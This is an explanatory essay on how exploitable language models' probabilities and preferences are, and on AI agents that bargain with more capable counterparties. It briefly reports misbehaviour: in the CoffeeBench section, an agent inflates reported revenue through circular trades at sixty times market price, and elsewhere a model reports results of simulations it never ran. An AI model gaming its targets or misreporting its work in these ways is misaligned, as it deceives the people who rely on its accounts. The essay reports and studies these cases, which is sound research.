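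Andrews and Sarkar got prices from models in the simplest way, by asking for them. They showed the models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that the next return would fall in a given range. They asked each question in a new session, so the model could not see its other answers.

Dragonevskiy asks yes-or-no questions and calculates the price from the probabilities the model gives each answer. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the price is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or $0.75. This method goes wrong easily. In one run, the letter for an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. Dragonevskiy found the error through Dutch books between question formats and discarded the run.

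The smallest Dutch books use two tickets. If the prices of a claim and its negation don't add up to $1, the exploiter gains half the difference per ticket. If two wordings of one question get different prices, the exploiter buys at the lower price, sells at the higher one, and again gains half the difference per ticket.

A Dutch book on a short chain of inference needs at least three tickets. If mountain A is higher than B, and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. Suppose a model prices the two premises at $0.90 each and the conclusion at $0.50. The exploiter sells the model a ticket on each premise for $1.80 in total and buys one on the conclusion for $0.50, which leaves it with $1.30. It never owes more than $1 overall, because if both premises are true, the conclusion ticket pays it $1. It therefore gains at least $0.30, or $0.10 per ticket.

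In longer chains, the doubts about the premises add up. If a model gives the first claim and ten further premises a probability of 0.99 each, it must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.89. Dragonevskiy also claims that an exploiter can profit from a model that is too confident in the conclusion. That doesn't follow from the chain alone, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails.

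### Low exploitability and near-total confidence

Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint, which has had no outside peer review, covers five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The first test covered four of them and used 600 groups of related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about invented things. Under a rule written down in advance, the project would end if all four models had a median exploitability below 0.05 within a single question format.

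| Model | Median within one format | Mean profit across two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

All four medians fell below the threshold. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for books within one format, then looked for other books in the same data. The larger profits came from asking the same question in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers. A profit above 0.25 means the two prices were more than $0.50 apart. Dragonevskiy chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test.

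The low medians are limited evidence of consistency, because a model that answers "yes" with complete certainty to everything would pass the tests on paraphrases, chains of inference and claims of the form "A and B". It would fail only the negation test, where it would price both A and not-A at $1. The largest model came close to this certainty. It was at least 95% confident in most of its answers on nearly every type of claim, including invented ones that it had no information about. Its median exploitability was close to zero for questions about capitals, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, out of a maximum of 0.50.

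SmolLM3 expressed much more confidence in real claims than in invented ones, so the problem may be specific to the Qwen models. Exploitability alone can't distinguish a model whose confidence is justified from one that is certain of everything.

### Training a model against an exploiter

Dragonevskiy also trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-ticket book. In the first experiment, two of the four training runs failed. In those runs, the model avoided Dutch books either by pricing everything near $0.50 or by giving confident, consistent answers that had nothing to do with the truth.

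The next experiment added a calibration term, which penalized the squared error on claims with known answers. A later experiment removed the exploiter and kept the calibration term, to test which of them caused the improvement. All the trained versions also learned from a set of true and false statements.

| Training | Median exploitability on negation | Mean profit across two formats |
|---|---|---|
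| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only (control) | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and exploiter | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term alone more than halved the exploitability on negation, because it taught the model that "not A" is false whenever A is true. The exploiter accounts for the rest of the drop and for all of the improvement across formats. Greater coherence didn't reduce accuracy here, as the fully trained model was right about 84.8% of new facts, compared with 83.2% for the control.

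The exploiter in these runs had a list of valid books. In another version, a small neural network had to choose among four real books and four decoys that did not guarantee a profit, using only the prices and surface features such as shared words. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the real books, and the model trained against it became about as hard to exploit as in the earlier runs.

Some of the improvement depends on wording. Phi-3.5, a model from a second family, had almost no exploitability on the negation phrase used in training. On a phrase not used in training, its exploitability was 0.005, still far below the control's 0.126. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed, although four later runs with different settings did not.

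### Why a perfect predictor of text can be exploitable

Developers train language models mostly to predict the next word of existing text. Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor can give different prices for the same claim.

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts A and writes formally 80% of the time. The other always denies A and writes formally 20% of the time. After a formal opening, the chance that the first author is writing is 80%, so the perfect predictor gives A a probability of 0.80. After a casual opening, it gives A a probability of 0.20. An exploiter who asks casually can buy a ticket on A for $0.20, then ask formally and sell one for $0.80. The payouts on the two tickets cancel out, and the exploiter keeps $0.60 whether or not A is true.

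In general, if the two authors write formally with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the profit is ρ on the pair of tickets, or ρ/2 per ticket. More text from the same authors wouldn't reduce the profit, because the predictor's probabilities already match the text exactly.

Style is evidence about who is writing, and it would be irrational to ignore it, so one could object that this predictor has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that when people use the model to answer questions, the person asking chooses the style, and that choice is no evidence about A. Next-word training doesn't include any information about which wordings a future user will regard as equivalent.

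The reply is reasonable, but it shows a mismatch between two tasks, and calling that a "defect" is misleading. It also depends on treating the wordings as equivalent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends testing a model within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

The theorem doesn't show how exploitable real chatbots are, because developers train them further after the prediction stage. Dragonevskiy also notes that finding a pattern that fits a theorem doesn't test it.

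### Separate chats and larger models

Much larger models also give incoherent prices when asked each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 14 tickets for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors all between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

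Even GPT-OSS-120B became more exploitable when the person asking made irrelevant remarks, such as mentioning that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. The worst remarks, such as a non-expert's hunch that the probability was around 70%, raised its exploitability about tenfold. Giving the model a count of past returns in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made it less coherent. Averaging the answers to five repeats of each question helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

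Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the incoherence. What remained was about as large as rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, a full set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 100%, and a narrower event shouldn't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Gemma 4 31B.

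A model whose earlier answers are in the same chat can make its later answers consistent with them. An exploiter would therefore do better to open a new chat for each ticket.

### Betting on a change of forecast

A model whose prices are coherent today can still be exploited if the average price it predicts for a later date differs from today's price. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Sunday a 50% chance but assigns equal probability to its Saturday forecast being 90% or 30%, which averages 60%. The exploiter buys a ticket from the forecaster for $0.50 that pays $1 if it rains, and sells the forecaster a contract for $0.60 that pays the ticket's Saturday price. On Saturday, the exploiter sells the ticket back at that price and uses the money to settle the contract. It keeps $0.10 whether or not it rains.

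The forecaster's wealth limits the size of this book. After the first two trades, the forecaster has lost $0.10 on each ticket sold and may owe another $1 on each. If it has $100 and must be able to cover both amounts, it can sell at most 100/1.10 tickets, or about 91, and loses about $9.09. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* gives the limit on this loss as D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, where D is the largest gap between a present probability and its expected later value. In this example, D is 0.10. The formula applies to any procedure that makes predictions and revises them, including a language model that receives new information in a chat.

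D is hard to measure because estimates from a limited sample of updates are biased. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* therefore uses a related distance that is easier to estimate. A large distance shows that the possible loss is large, but the possible loss may be large even when this distance is small.

How well a language model updates its probabilities depends partly on how much computation it does before answering. Filbry and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities of various laboratory results for eight fictional types of protein, then asked them to identify a protein from its results. The models' probabilities soon moved far from the correct ones when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but recent models that used it were almost exactly right. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never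 run. Once it could run code, its answers came close to the correct ones.

### Cycles in language models' preferences

A money pump needs a cycle in the model's preferences, and two studies seem to disagree about whether language models have such cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of items from lists of 50. The questions were which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

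Chawla and colleagues' main test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Every model broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

They suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings. If a model follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it will pick A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single one. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because for Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, the best-fitting mixture had only one ranking, and those choices still broke the rule.

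In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report much more consistency in seven other models. They had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities, and fitted one ranking to its choices in each subject area. These rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. The models also passed checks for circular preferences.

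The two results come from different models and questions, but both can be right even for the same model and questions. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs. If a model follows a ranking except that it prefers the third item to the first, the ranking predicts more than 99.9% of its choices, yet the first three items form a cycle.

A model can also break the stricter rule without having a cycle. Suppose it ranks A just above B and B well above C, but its judgement of A is very erratic. It will pick B over C almost every time, but A over either of the others only slightly more than half the time. This breaks the rule, which requires the model to pick A over C at least as often as it picks B over C.

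Andrews reports an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its choices scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means no detectable inconsistency, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But the test used only two goods and few budgets, so cycles had little chance to appear.

None of these tests offered a model a chain of trades, so they don't show that anyone could pump it. A model might not act on the preferences it reports. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for the model's higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers urged the models to do their best, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that models are safe from money pumps, because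 accepting a trade is more like choosing between two outcomes than writing an essay.

### What a passed test rules out

Andrews points out that if a full search of a fixed set of prices finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of those prices can show them to be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar run a full search, so a score of zero would rule out every Dutch book on their 14 tickets. A search limited to two or three tickets at a time, like Dragonevskiy's, can rule out only Dutch books that use that many tickets.

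Neither kind of search covers questions that the researchers didn't ask. In the tests on stocks, adding tickets that linked two companies increased the guaranteed profit, even though the prices for each company hadn't changed. GPT-OSS-120B would nearly pass if an auditor asked all 14 questions at once, but an exploiter could still mention a phone battery and ask them one at a time.

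## AI agents dealing with more capable counterparties

An AI agent is a language model that can act on someone's behalf, for instance by making offers and closing deals. Suppose a developer tests an agent against the best exploiters it can build, and none can profit from it. The agent then joins a market where some counterparties use more capable models. It seems to follow that the agent will lose money.

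That conclusion depends on several premises. The new counterparties must be able to find weaknesses that the tested exploiters missed and turn them into profitable trades. The agent must also have to trade, because an agent that can refuse every bad offer risks only missed opportunities. Several recent experiments in which language models of unequal ability bargain with one another bear on individual premises. None tests the whole inference, because none starts with an agent already shown to be safe from weaker opponents.

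### Three ways to lose

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer has the better negotiator, the price might be $50 instead of $60. The seller then gets a smaller share of the gain, but is still $10 better off than without a deal.

An agent can also lose because its counterparty makes better predictions. A dealer who can tell which used bicycles will soon break down can sell those to the agent and keep the rest. The dealer has an edge, although some of the agent's purchases will turn out well.

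Finally, the agent can suffer a guaranteed loss from a Dutch book or money pump, for instance by selling its bicycle for $50 and buying it back for $60.

An agent with consistent preferences can still get a small share of the gains from a trade. A seller that accepts any price above $40 is coherent, but a skilled buyer will pay it only $41.

### Better models get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence that a more capable model gets a larger share. In December 2025 the company set up a week-long market for 69 of its employees. Its Claude model interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained without asking anyone for approval.

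The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants exchanged the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The reported p-values (0.030 and 0.015) imply margins of error of about $2.40 and $2.00, so the true differences could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this comparison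 doesn't control for differences in what they sold. The same-item comparisons may also overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because their owners had asked for higher prices to begin with. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, with five different budgets for the buyer.

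Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a capability gap by comparing negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figures are changes in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as lost profit, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If a seller's costs were 70% of the usual price, a 14% price cut would take away nearly half its profit. The figures come from only 39 negotiations that all the pairings completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect real estate deals.

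In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six newer models bargain over an item worth 40 units to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer.

These experiments support the premise that more capable counterparties can use their ability to get better terms. But the agents were free to refuse a deal, and most of the losses consisted of getting a smaller share of a gain.

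### Where capability did not decide the outcome

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied bargaining over supply contracts. The seller had costs of $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell each unit for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger model earned more partly by holding out longer.

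But the instructions mattered more than the model. Each agent's prompt included the rate at which its payoff would shrink with every extra round, which the agent's owner can choose freely. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, changing which model was the seller moved the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points, while changing this rate moved it by about 40.

Liang and Xu also paired the top models of three companies. As sellers, Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the gains, GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Qwen3-Max kept 27%. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. All three were their makers' best models, so the comparison shows that models of similar rank can get very different shares. It doesn't show that a weaker model can beat a stronger one, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion.

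An agent may also fail to use what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, such as the price, color and warranty. In some trials they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. That side's written reasoning showed that it understood the list, yet when only the seller had one, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. So a better-informed counterparty does not always profit from its information, though a more capable model might succeed where this one did not.

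Some tactics take little capability. Ríos and colleagues found that opening offers strongly predicted final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.91 when Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained with itself. Cosentino and colleagues found that the final terms followed the first price more closely than they followed what the agents wanted. If the opening offer influences the final price, a weak exploiter could profit just by starting with an extreme one.

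A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it trades. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. Each tested model ran one roaster for 90 simulated days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Over three runs, Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 as the roaster. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $5,577, though it cost nearly four times as much to run.

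In shorter, 30-day runs, Sugiura and colleagues replaced the other firms' model with Qwen3.8-Flash, which appears to be weaker. Sonnet 5.5's profit rose from $4,324 to $7,920 and GPT-6 Astra's from $3,046 to $7,437, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained less than $50 each. Only some models therefore seem able to profit from weaker counterparties. However, part of the gain may have come from weaker competition, because the rival roaster also switched models.

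The farms in this market come closest to an agent that has to trade, because their beans spoil after 60 days, they pay fixed costs every day, and the roasters are their main customers. Sonnet 5.5 bargained them down to about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet 5.5's advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. The farms still shared in the gains from trade, since $4 was above the standard production cost of $2.

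### Certain losses, but no Dutch book

Some agents accepted contracts with a negative expected profit, even though Liang and Xu had told every agent to reject them. The least capable models accepted one in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the best. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale, so it would lose money on average, though not necessarily every time, because demand was uncertain. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its production cost, which guaranteed a loss. All these models were bargaining with copies of themselves, so an agent can make this mistake without facing a stronger opponent.

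Zhu and colleagues found similar errors. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Both rates were under 3% for o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Many of the errors occurred when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so at least one side had to break its limit to make a deal.

Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. In the examples Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller asked for the buyer's budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match. This would be a money pump if the buyer would then sell the item back at the retail price, but buyers in the experiment had no chance to do so.

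Goods did move in a circle in *CoffeeBench*. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their jobs unless they reached a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Neither firm took the other's money, since the two payments canceled out. The trades served to inflate both firms' reported revenue and would have deceived anyone who relied on the accounts.

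None of these experiments records one AI agent running a Dutch book or a money pump on another. Nor do they isolate the advantage of predicting better, since the agents mostly haggled over prices instead of betting on facts. Researchers have found Dutch books in language models' forecasts through their own calculations, with no AI exploiter on the other side. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that AI agents can't exploit one another in these ways, because the experiments were not designed to let them try. Most of the trades were single sales, and a money pump requires a series of trades.

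### Out-of-date tests and unnoticed losses

A safety test against today's exploiters loses value as models improve. Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in *Project Deal* in December 2025, and by the following autumn Sugiura and colleagues were testing Opus 5.5. An old exploitability score is therefore at best a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is now. A useful test report would name the models that played the exploiter, and the developer would repeat the test when better models came out.

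The agent's owner may not notice the loss. Of the *Project Deal* participants, 28 had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Participants also rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to be sure. Even if 65% of people in this position preferred the Opus result, the difference would be statistically significant in a survey of 28 only about three times in ten. However, these participants could compare the markets side by side, while an ordinary customer would see only one result.

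Good records would help agents deal with more capable counterparties. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent booking a three-night hotel stay on a fixed budget. The hotel's page didn't show whether the full price would fit the budget, and the agent held the only record of the terms it had seen. If agents save every offer, their owners can compare the prices they paid with what others paid, which is more informative than asking whether a deal felt fair.

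### Limits on what an agent may trade

A limit works regardless of the counterparty's model if a separate program enforces it. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for less capable models. This check would have blocked the sales below cost. According to *Paying to Know* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol can tie an agent's purchases to its owner's budget and other constraints.

However, an owner can lose money by telling the agent its budget. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount fell by nearly 9 percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. The owner could instead enforce the budget in the payment system and give the agent only a lower target price, so that the agent couldn't reveal the real limit to a seller.

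Limits also need to cover the total across trades, not just each trade. An agent that may spend at most $5 at a time can still lose $1,000 to a money pump that takes $1 a thousand times. A limit based on the agent's current wealth has the same problem. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* requires an agent to be able to cover its possible payouts. In the earlier example of a changing forecast, this rule limits the loss from one book to about 9% of the agent's wealth, but an exploiter that could repeat such a book on ten different questions would leave the agent with about 39% of its money.

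Spending limits can matter as much as the agent's consistency. If an exploiter finds one inconsistency and raises the stakes, a more consistent agent with no limit can lose far more than a less consistent one with a low limit. But a spending limit doesn't get the agent a better share of each deal.

### Competition, reputation and equal access to models

Market forces might shrink the problem. A weak negotiator needs less skill when several buyers want what it is selling. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what an item is worth to it can't do better than to bid that amount. A simple program can follow this rule as well as the most capable model.

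*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this approach. In its experiments with rules for matching participants to one another, the standard theory's predictions about stable and efficient outcomes largely held for AI agents. But the agents exploited rules that rewarded misstating preferences, so markets for AI agents may need stricter rules than markets for people. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current protocols let agents reach a service, pay for it and check who they are dealing with, but lack rules for deciding who gets something that many agents want.

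Competition doesn't remove the advantage of better prediction. In an auction for an item of uncertain value, an agent that tends to overestimate the value will win too often and pay too much.

Reputation works only if victims can recognize what happened. The equal fairness ratings in *Project Deal* suggest that customer reviews wouldn't have shown which agents took the larger share. Current reputation systems are also crude. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that the agent platform Agentverse offers a single star rating. Reputation should work better against money pumps, because anyone can easily check a list of trades that leaves the victim with the same goods and less money.

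Giving everyone the same model would remove the gap in capability, and this need not be expensive, as Sonnet 5.5's results show. It wouldn't make the shares equal, though. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 91% of the gains. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had copies of GPT-4.1 mini negotiate the price of a house. The median price was $225,000, the least the seller would accept, while people in the same situation settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. (They also claim that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small models, each against itself.)

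A bias towards buyers evens out for someone who buys as much as they sell, but it works against a company that mostly sells, just as a bias towards sellers works against a customer who mostly buys. Two copies of a model can also have different information, and a copy that knows a secret, like the exploiter with the two primes, can still beat the other.
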